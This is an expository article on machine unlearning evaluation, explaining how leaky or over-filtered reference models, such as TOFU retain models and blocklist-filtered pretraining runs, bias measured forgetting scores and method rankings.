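# How knowledge left in imperfect reference models biases unlearning evaluations

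## What is a reference model in unlearning research, and what should it show?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove from a trained model the influence of particular records, or a body of knowledge the model learned from them. To judge whether it has worked, researchers often compare the treated model with a reference model, a second model that never trained on the material. Any flaws in the reference model carry over into the evaluation of the method.

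The original motive for unlearning was legal. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and many researchers think this right extends to models trained on that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this interpretation is still debated. It also explains that a model learns from the data of thousands of people or more, so deleting the whole model at one person's request would be extreme. Copyright was the next motive. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over their articles. A newer motive is safety. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of open-weight models, which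 anyone can download and alter.

These motives don't all require the same operation. Someone who asks for deletion can point to particular records, but someone who wants a model not to know how to make a virus more infectious can only name a subject, and nobody has a complete list of the documents the model learned it from. Xu and colleagues observe that this second kind of request needs an explicit target and an explicit reference, because the training data alone doesn't provide either. Target knowledge is the knowledge a method should remove, and residual knowledge is whatever part of it a model still has afterwards.

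### Why a low score is not enough

One way to test unlearning is to ask the model about what it should have forgotten and see whether it fails, and many benchmarks do roughly this. A common score is ROUGE, which measures how much of a correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The score can misrepresent how much knowledge remains in the model. In an example from *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model is asked who wrote the Harry Potter books. A reply that correctly names J.K. Rowling gets a lower ROUGE score than one that copies the phrasing of the stored answer but gives the wrong name, so the model that answered correctly appears to have forgotten more. A model can also learn to refuse, which drives the score towards zero without removing the knowledge. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built a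 benchmark called BLUR, found that supposedly forgotten material often comes back after a little further training on harmless text.

Another problem is that a model that never saw the data can still score above zero. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.36 on ROUGE before training on these answers and 0.98 afterward. Because the authors are fictional, the 0.36 can't come from memory. Presumably it comes from repeating the wording of the question and guessing the rest. An unlearning method that lowers the score to 0.05 has therefore pushed it far below that of a model that never learned the material.

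Methods do overshoot in this way. *TOFU* has since become a standard benchmark, and *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) used it to test six methods that make the correct answers less likely. Five of the six reached or passed the reference model's level of forgetting at some of the learning rates tried. The methods' training objectives reward ever lower likelihood and set no stopping point. The paper also cites earlier work showing that excessive forgetting can itself reveal that the data had been in the training set, which is close to the opposite of what someone making a privacy request wants.

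Questions about the deleted text also don't cover everything a model learned from it. In *Position*, a paper arguing that the field overuses the term "machine unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model stops answering the questions in that dataset but still solves hard problems of the same type. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the model could have solved those problems without the traces, which questions about the deleted data can't show.

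### The definition

Formally, let $D$ be the training data and let the forget set $F$ be the part of $D$ whose influence should be removed. The rest, $D \setminus F$, is the retain set $R$. Training involves randomness (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so the same data can yield many slightly different models, and the definition therefore compares distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as training on $R$ alone.

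Hardly anyone can meet that standard at scale. The approximate version, which Yoon and colleagues give in a general form, asks only that the two distributions lie close together:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is a model trained on the retain set, $\mathcal{L}(\cdot)$ is the distribution each model is drawn from, and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable distance. $\mathrm{Dist}$ can be any reasonable measure of distance, and may compare the models' weights or their behaviour on some distribution of prompts. One popular choice, borrowed from differential privacy, requires that no outcome be much more probable under one procedure than under the other. Yoon and colleagues leave the choice of measure open, but they always compare against the model trained without $F$.

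In practice, evaluators don't compare whole distributions. They compare one unlearned model with one reference on a finite list of prompts, and each of these shortcuts loses information. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured this loss. They taught invented facts to open models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, then built a closely matched reference by replaying the identical training stream without the facts to be forgotten. When they rebuilt that reference from independent draws, the score for an individual fact moved by as much as 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile. (A nat is a unit of log probability, equal to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) A single retrained model is therefore what they call "one realization of retraining", and differences smaller than this variation mean little.

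The choice of prompts mattered more. Some unlearned models looked adequate when compared with the reference on the phrasings used in training. But on paraphrases of the same facts, their loss averaged 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned them. A lower loss means the model gives the true answer a higher probability, so these models had kept knowledge that the training phrasings didn't reveal. The gap is about three times the noise from retraining, though the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems because the models were small and the facts artificial.

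### Three kinds of reference

The reference model that takes the least compute to make leaves out the forget set only during fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that follows pretraining. In *TOFU*, Maini and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then apply unlearning to it. They fine-tune another copy, called the retain model, on everything except the 2, 10 or 20 authors in the forget set. This extra run takes little compute because the dataset is small. And because the authors are fictitious, the original pretraining data shouldn't contain them. But both copies share the same pretraining, so a retain model of this kind can't be used to judge whether unlearning has removed something a model learned in pretraining.

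With small models, researchers can retrain from scratch. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) does this for a network that judges how engaged people are in recorded clips. The reference has the same architecture, preprocessing and training procedure as the original, and the only change is that it is trained without any clips of the forgotten people. The paper retrains because an update can easily ruin a model's predictions on those people without bringing it any closer to the retrained model. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) likewise retrains classifiers on the retain set alone and calls the result the "gold standard", the field's usual name for it.

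A language model pretrained on filtered text is the most ambitious kind of reference model, and it fits the definition most loosely. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read). They trained one on unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist of hazardous biology vocabulary, which excluded 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They were studying safeguards for open-weight models, but they also suggest using the models to test unlearning algorithms. Researchers can apply an algorithm to the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered model.

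But the forget set here is whatever the blocklist caught, not data specified in a request, and the researchers say they "erred on the side of over-filtering" to miss less. The filtered models also differ from the unfiltered ones in that they saw some of their data twice, because matching the number of training tokens took slightly more than one pass through what remained.

### Why most evaluations use a proxy

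For a large language model, the reference model in the formal definition is usually impractical to obtain. Hu and colleagues note that retraining is expensive, that the evaluator may not have access to the original training data, and that often nobody can trace a behaviour to particular data points, so it isn't clear what to leave out. Bogen and colleagues add that many thousands of people might ask for deletion. A company could batch their requests, but it would still have to retrain repeatedly, each time discarding the work that went into the previous model.

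Requiring a retrained model is also somewhat circular because, as Miao and colleagues point out, anyone who had that model could use it and would not need unlearning. Benchmarks avoid this problem by using cases small enough to make retraining practical. Outside benchmarks, researchers look for substitutes. Miao and colleagues start from the public model as it was before fine-tuning and use a validation set to correct for what the retained data would have changed. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the original model's predictions on held-out examples to represent how a model behaves on data it hasn't seen, and trains the forget-set predictions towards that behaviour. The paper acknowledges that the forget set still influences the original model, though the method uses that model's predictions only on other inputs.

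### The ideal reference and two ways to miss it

All of these reference models approximate an ideal one that researchers mostly can't build. The ideal reference lacks exactly the target knowledge and is otherwise the same as the original model. A real reference is leaky if it contains some of the target knowledge, and over-filtered if it also lacks harmless knowledge that it should have.

Bogen and colleagues illustrate both problems with an image generator that has to forget Spiderman. Engineers delete every copyrighted picture of him that they can find and retrain. The new model is a leaky reference, because the training data still contains photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, and the model may draw him quite well from those. The engineers then also delete comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and anything with a human shape. The resulting model is over-filtered,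 because it can't draw a garden spider or a man in a red jumper either. The right boundary lies somewhere between these, and Bogen and colleagues think that setting it involves difficult and perhaps arbitrary choices, which someone has to make before the "gold standard" can serve as a baseline.

The faults can occur together. A keyword filter could remove most textbook virology and still let through a forum post that spells out the one dangerous detail.

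Whether leftover knowledge is a fault in a reference model depends on whether the unlearning method claims to remove the influence of particular data or the knowledge itself. Suppose a newspaper has its articles deleted from the training data, but the same facts appear in other sources that the developer may lawfully use. A model retrained without the articles will still know the facts. Yoon and colleagues consider this the correct outcome, because the claim concerned the influence of the articles, and an unlearned model should be able to answer as well. But if the aim is that the model not know how to culture a pathogen, a reference model that can still explain the procedure is faulty, whichever document it learned this from.

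### The call for stated provenance

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified set of training data, with retraining as the baseline. They would give refusal training, fact editing and the suppression of hazardous knowledge other names. But Bogen and colleagues describe a field in which the term now also covers suppressing outputs, though they too warn against treating suppression and removal as interchangeable.

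In their position paper, Yoon and colleagues ask anyone who claims a model has unlearned something to report a reference model "with provenance". Ideally, this is a model retrained without the forget set under matched settings. Failing that, they accept the strongest available proxy: a model that repeats only the fine-tuning stage, a retraining study at smaller scale, or the strongest checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training. They want researchers to state what the proxy approximates and what it doesn't, report how far the unlearned model is from the reference, and measure general usefulness against the reference too. They answer the objection that nobody can retrain a frontier model by saying that a researcher without a reference can justify a proxy or make a smaller claim.

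They say current practice falls short of this. *TOFU* supplies a retain model as a reference, but several later papers use its questions without that model. MUSE, another benchmark, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one when it tests for privacy leaks, but treats a lower score as better when it tests for memorised text. RWKU, which covers facts about real people, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, use no retrained reference.

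How much a reader can infer about a reference model's knowledge from a description of its training data depends on the kind of reference. For *TOFU*, a reader can infer nearly everything, because the facts exist only in the dataset and leaving out a fictional author's 20 questions removes all information about that author. O'Brien and colleagues thoroughly document the blocklist used for their filtered models and the share of documents it removed, but a reader still doesn't know what the other 91.58% of the documents taught the model about biology.

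## Why does a model trained without the data still know some of it?

Even on *TOFU*, a model trained without an author's 20 questions can still get some details about that author right. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, asked the retain model 400 questions about 20 omitted authors and found details from the omitted answers in nearly a quarter of its replies. The effect can be larger with text from the web. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, deleted passages that a language model had memorised from its training data and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

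Neither model underwent unlearning. Both trained without the deleted text, so they must have got the information from documents the filter missed, from near-copies, from earlier training, by inference, or by guessing well.

### Documents the filter missed

Deleting documents requires a rule for finding them. The easiest case is a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article, because deleting that article removes everything about the person from the training data. Maini and colleagues had this case in mind when they designed *TOFU*, and they expect most erasure requests to concern similarly rare documents. They ask what it would mean to forget former presidents, superheroes and pop stars, who appear throughout the training data.

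Many textbooks, papers, news reports and forum posts discuss hazardous subjects, and a filter has to recognise these documents by a proxy such as vocabulary. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used, for example, misses a document that describes a dangerous procedure in everyday words. We can only find out how often this happens by measuring it.

The rule also depends on how the developer defines the target. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget bomb-making must forget only the instructions for building a weapon or also broadly relevant chemistry. Forgetting Stephen King could mean forgetting his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Whichever boundary the developer picks, documents just outside it will pass the filter, and some will contain part of what the developer wanted removed.

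### Near-copies and partial overlaps

A specific text should be easier to find, because a program can search for its exact words. Liu and colleagues tested whether such a search is enough. They trained four models from scratch, with 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each model trained on the same 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

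They then looked for text the models had memorised. For every training document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and had it continue by always choosing the most probable next token. If the model's next 25 tokens matched the document exactly, they added the 50-token sequence to a list. The smallest model yielded 76,648 sequences and the largest 175,813.

The next step was to delete those sequences from the training data. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. The researchers slid a 50-token window across the data and deleted the window whenever it shared any n-gram with a listed sequence. At $n=50$ this removes only exact copies. At $n=5$ it removes any window with five consecutive tokens in common with a listed sequence, which is a severe filter. Finally they trained a new model of the same size on what was left and repeated the completion test. The share of listed sequences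 that the new model still completed exactly was:

| Model size | Sequences listed | $n=50$ (exact copies) | $n=20$ | $n=10$ | $n=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

The choice of $n$ mattered much more than model size, which made little difference above the smallest model. Using $n=20$ instead of removing only exact copies cut the share of sequences that survived from about 40% to about 8%, while removing only 0.6% of all training tokens. Using $n=10$ removed 1.6%. Using $n=5$ removed about 31%, and even then about 1% of the sequences survived.

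These figures count only perfect completions. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, allowing up to five wrong tokens raises the share that survives the exact filter from 40% to 54%. At $n=5$, it raises the share only from 1.1% to 1.4%, so the stricter filters weren't just turning perfect copies into slightly imperfect ones.

To find out why the models could still complete these passages, the researchers took two surviving sequences at each of $n=50$, 20 and 10 and searched the original training data for similar text. They found near-copies of all six. One sequence was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. One web page had replaced the words "speedy and public" with an ellipsis, and another had changed some capital letters and punctuation. Neither page matched the deleted sequence exactly, but together they contained nearly all of it.

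Many other survivors were boilerplate. A genealogy site used the same sentences about crests and coats of arms for many surnames, so deleting one family's page left the wording on others. As the filter became stricter, the survivors shifted towards patterns that a model can continue, such as the alphabet, the ten times table, or a list of US states by abbreviation. The researchers checked this by testing the survivors on the original GPT-2 XL and on another model trained on entirely separate web data, and by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro which ones were pattern continuations. On all three measures, survivors of stricter filters looked more like patterns.

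Liu and colleagues report that no surviving sequence needed "creative generalization", their term for anything beyond reconstructing nearby text or continuing a recognisable pattern. But one of their $n=5$ examples is a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office. Given Washington's entry and the start of Adams's, the model continued with Jefferson and Madison and the correct dates. Continuing this list requires knowing who came next and when, even if the list could be called a pattern. Presumably the model learned these facts from pages that stated them in other words. If so, this is the most relevant example for anyone who wants to remove knowledge, because a very strict text filter removed the wording but not the facts.

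The 40% figure may not hold for text in general, because it's a share of the passages that the original model had memorised. Models tend to memorise text that recurs, and such text is also the most likely to have near-copies. A paragraph that appears on only one web page should be much less likely to survive removal from the training data. The test also began at the start of each document, where websites often put boilerplate.

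To check how much of this was chance, the researchers also trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model five times on the same filtered data. After exact filtering, the share of sequences that survived stayed between 39.6% and 43.6%. But the set differed somewhat between runs, and only 34,185 sequences, about 23% of the original list, survived in all five. The amount of residue seems to depend mainly on the data, while which passages survive depends partly on chance. Yang and Yeung similarly found that scores for individual facts vary between retrained references. A single reference model can therefore give a decent estimate of the total but a misleading result for a particular passage.

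A model can learn to reproduce a text from training data that overlaps little with it. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues picked texts too recent for their models to have trained on, including a newspaper article and a blog post about a quantum chip. They fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters only on corrupted versions of these texts, using up to 2,000 versions of each. When they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, in different places each time, even the smallest model learned to reproduce the original exactly. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case generally worked too, but cutting the text into short chunks surrounded by random tokens mostly didn't.

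Here, larger models did better under the same conditions, and the researchers expect frontier models to do better still. This kind of pretraining corpus has to be built deliberately, so the result doesn't give a rate for ordinary data. But it is a reason not to assume that the flat trend in the table continues for models hundreds of times larger.

### Inference from harmless data

A model may also infer the target from things it was allowed to learn. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, the target is the fact that Paris is the capital of France. A model that keeps the statement that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France, and also knows that the tower is in Paris, can recover the deleted fact.

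Sometimes the retained facts only narrow down the answer. In a test from *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), a model has to unlearn a woman's occupation but keep her university major. If the major were nursing, anyone could make a good first guess at her occupation. Whether that guess counts as residual knowledge depends partly on how confident the model is and how often such guesses are right.

The *GONE* benchmark (2026) tests for this kind of recovery by checking whether a model can still infer a forgotten fact from paraphrases, from the same relation stated in reverse, or by chaining several facts together. It scores a bigger drop in these abilities as better unlearning, which makes sense if the fact should be unavailable by any means. But a reference model trained on all the neighbouring facts may still make some of these inferences. An unlearned model that can't make those has lost more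 than it would have by never seeing the deleted fact.

A model can also learn the same skills from other data. An image classifier retrained without a set of pictures can still label about 94% of them correctly because it learned the categories from other pictures. Its accuracy on the deleted pictures is therefore not evidence that it retained them.

It is harder to establish how much a language model can infer about a hazardous subject from ordinary science. Liu and colleagues' results don't settle this, because they tested models of at most 2.8 billion parameters and asked for exact wording. A model could derive a laboratory procedure from textbook biology and express it in words that match no deleted document. The filter would then appear to have worked on the completion test. This kind of inference will probably matter more as models get better at reasoning, and no improvement in text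 matching will prevent it.

### Knowledge from before fine-tuning

*TOFU* uses fictitious authors so that pretraining can't supply the answers, and later papers generally accept that this works. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) states that none of the benchmark's knowledge can appear in pretraining data and treats the retain model as an approximation of the ideal outcome.

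The authors are invented, but their biographies include real birthplaces and familiar occupations, and GPT-4, which wrote them, learned to write biographies from much the same sort of text as other language models. Maini and colleagues noticed this risk while building the dataset. They used a generic prompt to make a trial version with 50 authors, most of whom were born between 1970 and 1980, with unusually many births in 1975 and in August. The book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers", and most of the authors had been to university and wrote in a "magical" style.

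A model could have guessed a lot about one of those authors without reading anything about them. For the final version, Maini and colleagues specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in the prompt, and took words for the book titles from a dataset of real books. They inspected the result and judged it much more varied. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because GPT-4 still wrote everything the prompt left open.

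When the knowledge is real, leaving data out of fine-tuning may have no effect. *Forget What Comes Next* also tests unlearning on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, using Zephyr-7B. That model was never fine-tuned on the forget data, so the paper attributes its hazardous knowledge to its general training, including pretraining. A *TOFU*-style reference can't be made for this case because there is no fine-tuning on the forget data to omit. A reference without the knowledge would require a filtered pretraining run or a checkpoint from before the model learned it.

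### Guesses that look like knowledge

The retain model's answers about the *TOFU* authors left out of its training data probably come from several of these routes. Kim and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and the benchmark's largest forget set, 400 questions about 20 authors. They gave GPT-4o the question, the stored answer and the model's reply, and asked whether the reply leaked specific information that the question didn't already give away. They repeated each judgement and took the majority verdict.

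The full model, trained on all 200 authors, leaked information in 98.25% of its replies. The retain model did so in 23.75%, or 95 of 400 questions. The researchers also used GPT-4o to rewrite each question in five ways that left out the author's name and other identifying details. On these indirect questions, the full model leaked in 15.60% of replies and the retain model in 3.60%. On both kinds of question, the retain model leaked about a quarter as often as the full model.

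Kim and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the retained and forgotten examples. Both sets came from the same template, so a model fine-tuned on 180 of the authors also learns a lot about the other 20: what the questions are about, how long and how flattering the answers are, and which kinds of detail tend to go with which kinds of author. When asked a similar question about a new name, it can give a typical answer, which is sometimes right. They think that fine-tuning on a narrow task makes this especially likely.

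The printed examples suggest that guessing also plays a part. One question asks how the author Elvin Mammadov drew inspiration from his home city, Baku. The stored answer mentions the city's rich culture, history and bustling life, and the retain model's answer mentions its rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. Most people could have written that without having heard of Mammadov or the benchmark. Another question asks whether anyone has adapted Adib Jarrah's books for the screen. Both answers are that nobody has, but that the books would be well suited to it.

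Other correct answers are less obvious. When asked whether Aysha Al-Hashim had ever tried another genre, the model correctly named historical fiction, though that's a fairly safe guess. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's gender, it replied that she was a member of the LGBTQ+ community, which is an odd answer to the question but matches the stored answer. The model may have learned to pair that question with that answer from a retained author.

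The instructions to the judge probably inflate the rate somewhat. They define leakage as information that a model is unlikely to guess from the question, which should exclude the answer about Baku. But in borderline cases they also require a "yes" if any fact in the reply matches the correct answer, so a lucky guess counts as a leak. To separate guessing from what the model learned about the other authors, one could ask the base model the same 400 questions before it had trained on any of them. Without that comparison, 23.75% is best read as how often the retain model's answers match, for whatever reason.

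Yoon and colleagues also mention that a retrained model that lacks the relevant evidence may invent a plausible answer. Most of these answers will be wrong, but some will be right, and a score that checks only whether the answer matches can't distinguish correct guesses from knowledge the model learned in training. Multiple-choice tests make this worse, since a model can pick the right option by chance or from how the options are worded.

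One solution is to choose a target that nobody can guess. *Forget What Comes Next* includes a test based on noise in the training data. For a model that wasn't trained on the noise, the test statistic follows a standard normal distribution. Training on the noise pushes the statistic's average above zero. Because the baseline is known in advance, *Forget What Comes Next* can check for forgetting without a retrained model. Biographies have no such known baseline, so *TOFU* requires training a retain model to measure how well a model can guess the answers without training on them.

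### Which leftovers are errors?

Yoon and colleagues treat any capability that the unlearned model has and the reference model lacks as evidence that the deleted data still has influence. They also hold that unlearning shouldn't suppress capabilities the reference has. This makes the reference correct by definition, which is reasonable when the claim is that a dataset has been deleted, provided the reference was trained without that dataset. When the claim is that a model lacks some hazardous knowledge, the reference can't be assumed correct, and any of that knowledge it holds is a fault.

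The simplest reason is that the filter missed some documents. If a missed document was listed for deletion, the reference model has trained on part of the forget set, so it is leaky whether the claim is about deleting a dataset or removing hazardous knowledge. If the document is an independent source that nobody asked to delete, what the model learned from it is legitimate under a claim of dataset deletion but still counts as leakage under a claim of hazardous knowledge removal.

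Near-copies are harder to handle because someone first has to decide whether they belong to the forget set. Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove an article, and another site has reposted it with two words changed. A filter for exact copies would leave the repost in, and the newspaper probably wouldn't accept that its article had been removed. Liu and colleagues suggest that a unit of data could be a group of similar sequences. Under that definition, many of the passages that survived exact filtering are evidence of incomplete deletion, but if the forget set contains only exact strings, a properly retrained model should still be able to produce them. The surviving alphabets and times tables aren't a fault under any sensible definition. Liu and colleagues also warn that even retraining from scratch may not stop a model from producing a particular text, so anyone who needs that guarantee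 can't rely on unlearning alone.

A model can also infer missing knowledge from the data it was trained on, which causes the most trouble for the idea of an ideal reference. Inferred knowledge is part of the correct target if the claim is that a dataset was deleted, but it's a fault, possibly one that nobody can fix, if the claim is that the knowledge is absent. If a dangerous procedure follows from ordinary virology, no training set will produce a capable model that knows all of the virology and can't work out the procedure, so the ideal reference doesn't exist even in principle. The evaluator has to either accept a reference that can work out the procedure or remove some of the virology and accept an over-filtered one.

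Whether a reference model may keep knowledge from pretraining depends on which stages of training the unlearning claim covers. If a developer promises only to remove a customer's fine-tuning data, the reference can be made by repeating the fine-tuning without that data, and it may keep anything the base model already knew. If the claim also covers pretraining, the reference is leaky because it retains knowledge it should lack.

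Guessing isn't residual knowledge under either claim, but it still affects scores. *TOFU*'s main forgetting score handles this sensibly. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* explains that the score measures how strongly the unlearned model and the retain model each favor correct answers over incorrect ones, then uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of results are distinguishable. A method does well if its unlearned model guesses about as well as the retain model. For hazardous knowledge, an occasional lucky answer is of little use to someone who can't tell it from the wrong ones. A guess that is usually right should be classed as inference.

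Kim and colleagues take a stricter view and aim to keep the target information out of a model's replies, wherever the model learned it. Their system, CURE, compares each draft reply with a stored list of facts to withhold and rewrites any that match. It leaked on only 2.25% of the direct questions, about a tenth of the retain model's rate. That's better than retraining for a person who doesn't want a chatbot discussing them, but CURE would be worthless as evidence that a dataset has been deleted, because it leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and needs a copy of the forbidden facts to work.

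## Which way does the verdict err when the reference is wrong?

If a reference model retains more of the target knowledge than it should, an unlearning method can match it without removing everything, and so looks better than it is. If the reference has also lost harmless knowledge, a method that removed exactly the right things can look incomplete. With some scores, these errors only misplace the pass mark and the methods stay in the right order, but with others the worse method can rank first.

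### The reference's error in the measured gap

Suppose a test gives a higher score to a model that knows more of the target. Call the original model's score $O$, the unlearned model's $U$, the actual reference's $R$ and the ideal reference's $R^*$. The evaluator wants to know $U - R^*$, which is how much the method left behind. Nobody has the ideal reference, so the evaluator measures $U - R$ instead:

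$$U - R = (U - R^*) - (R - R^*)$$

The last term is the reference's error. A leaky reference has $R > R^*$, so the measured gap is smaller than the true one. An over-filtered reference has lost harmless knowledge that would have helped it answer or guess, so it can have $R < R^*$, which makes the measured gap too large.

Many evaluators prefer to report the fraction forgotten, which is the drop from the original to the unlearned model divided by the drop from the original to the reference, or $(O-U)/(O-R)$. The error carries over, as these invented numbers show:

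| Reference | $O$ | $U$ | $R$ | $R^*$ | Measured fraction | True fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 60 | 35 | 35 | 25 | 25/25 = 100% | 25/35 = 71% |
| Over-filtered | 60 | 35 | 27 | 35 | 25/33 = 76% | 25/25 = 100% |

The original model's score is the same in both rows, and so is the unlearned model's. With the leaky reference, the method has left 10 points of knowledge in place, but it looks perfect because the reference has the same 10 points. With the over-filtered reference, the method has removed everything it should, but the removal looks only three-quarters complete.

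The measured fraction is the true fraction multiplied by $(O-R^*)/(O-R)$. The same leak therefore inflates the fraction more when the original and the reference score close together. If the ideal reference would score 35 points below the original, a 5-point leak multiplies the fraction by 35/30, or about 1.17. If it would score only 10 points below, the same leak doubles the fraction, so a true fraction of 50% is measured as 100%.

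The drop in accuracy from the original model to the reference can be small. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that a retrained model still correctly answers 77–85% of the questions about the deleted data, because some of the answers follow from the data kept for retraining. Even if the original model answered every question correctly, the drop would be only 15 to 23 points.

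An average can also hide the error. If a reference scores 10 points too high on half the questions and 10 points too low on the other half, its average error is zero, but the verdict is wrong on both halves.

### One-sided scores keep the ranking and move the pass mark

A one-sided score counts a method as successful if $U \le R$. Every method is compared with the same reference, so an error in $R$ shifts all the gaps between $U$ and $R$ by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. Ranking methods by the fraction forgotten also gives the same order, because the error multiplies every method's result by the same factor.

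A wrong reference sets the pass mark at its own score, $R$, instead of the score a correct reference would get, $R^*$. If the reference is leaky, $R$ is too high, and any method that scores between $R^*$ and $R$ passes when it should fail. If the reference is over-filtered, $R$ is too low, and any method that scores between $R$ and $R^*$ fails when it should pass.

Some published methods pass by margins narrow enough for this to matter. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *MUSE*, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Two of their scores measure how closely a model's output matches the forgotten material, one when the model continues the text and the other when it answers questions about it. In the results table, a method succeeds on these if it scores no higher than a retrained model.

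On questions about the news articles, the retrained model scored 33.1. A method that reverses training on the forget set while continuing to train on the retain set scored 31.0, passing by 2.1 points. Another method, Who's Harry Potter, steers a model's predictions away from those of a copy trained further on the forget set. On continuing the text, it scored 19.7 and the retrained model scored 20.8, so it passed by 1.1 points. If the retrained model's scores were too high by more than these margins, both passes would be wrong.

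Whether the retrained model's score is too high depends again on the claim. In the Harry Potter test, the retain set consists of fan wiki articles, and the retrained model scored 28.9 on questions about the books. That score indicates a leak only if the model isn't supposed to know the stories.

A one-sided score also fails to detect excessive forgetting, whichever reference is used. Plain gradient ascent, which only reverses training on the forget set, scored 0 on both tests and passed both, but it also scored 0 on questions about the news articles the model was supposed to retain.

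### Two-sided scores can change the ranking

To catch overshooting, an evaluator can use a two-sided score such as $|U - R|$, which measures distance from the reference in either direction. Such a score is more sensitive to errors in the reference. For the leaky reference in the table, $R = 35$ and $R^* = 25$. A method that scores 33 is 2 points from the reference and a method that scores 25 is 10 points from it, so the method at 33 ranks higher, even though the one at 25 removed exactly what it should have.

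There is a simple rule for when this happens. Let two methods score $a$ and $b$, with $a < b$, and let $m = (a+b)/2$ be their midpoint. Comparing the squared distances to the reference gives

$$(b-R)^2 - (a-R)^2 = (b-a)(a+b-2R) = 2(b-a)(m-R)$$

Since $b-a$ is positive, the method at $a$ is closer to the actual reference exactly when $R < m$, and closer to the ideal reference exactly when $R^* < m$. So the two references rank the methods in opposite orders exactly when the midpoint $m$ lies between $R$ and $R^*$. If $m$ equals one of them, that reference gives a tie. In the example, $m$ is 29, which lies between 25 and 35.

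The rule also implies that when a wrong reference changes the order, it always moves up the method that kept more of the target knowledge if the reference is leaky, and the one that kept less if it is over-filtered.

An over-filtered reference can encourage excessive forgetting. In the second row of the table, $R = 27$ and $R^* = 35$. A method that scores 35 is exactly right but gets a gap of 8, while a method that scores 28 gets a gap of 1. A developer who adjusts the settings to minimise the gap will end up at 27 and will probably have damaged some harmless knowledge.

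Two methods that clearly forget too little, scoring above both $R$ and $R^*$, keep their order because their midpoint is also above both references. The risk of a swap is greatest among methods that fall on both sides of the reference, which happens in practice. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* found that aggressive updates push models past the retrained one, mainly at the largest learning rate tested.

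A narrow margin between two methods isn't enough to make their ranking vulnerable to a faulty reference. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) compared methods for removing half of one category from image classifiers. For their main table, they averaged each method's absolute distance from a retrained model over four accuracy measures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, their own method, RURK, had an average gap of 2.65 points, compared with 2.71 for another method, NegGrad+.

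On each of the four measures, both methods scored on the same side of the retrained model. For example, they misclassified 14.63% and 14.00% of the forgotten images, while the retrained model misclassified 9.47%. As long as a corrected reference stayed on the same side of both methods, the difference between their distances from it wouldn't change. Random variation between training runs is a bigger threat to this ranking, because RURK's 14.63% has a standard deviation of 2.17 points over three runs.

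### Relearning tests

A relearning test trains the unlearned model further on the target data and measures how long the knowledge takes to return. A longer time indicates less remaining knowledge, so the direction of the comparison reverses, and a method passes if it takes at least as long as the reference. A leaky reference relearns too quickly, which makes the test too easy to pass. An over-filtered reference may have to learn background material as well as the target, so it could take longer than the ideal reference and make the test too hard.

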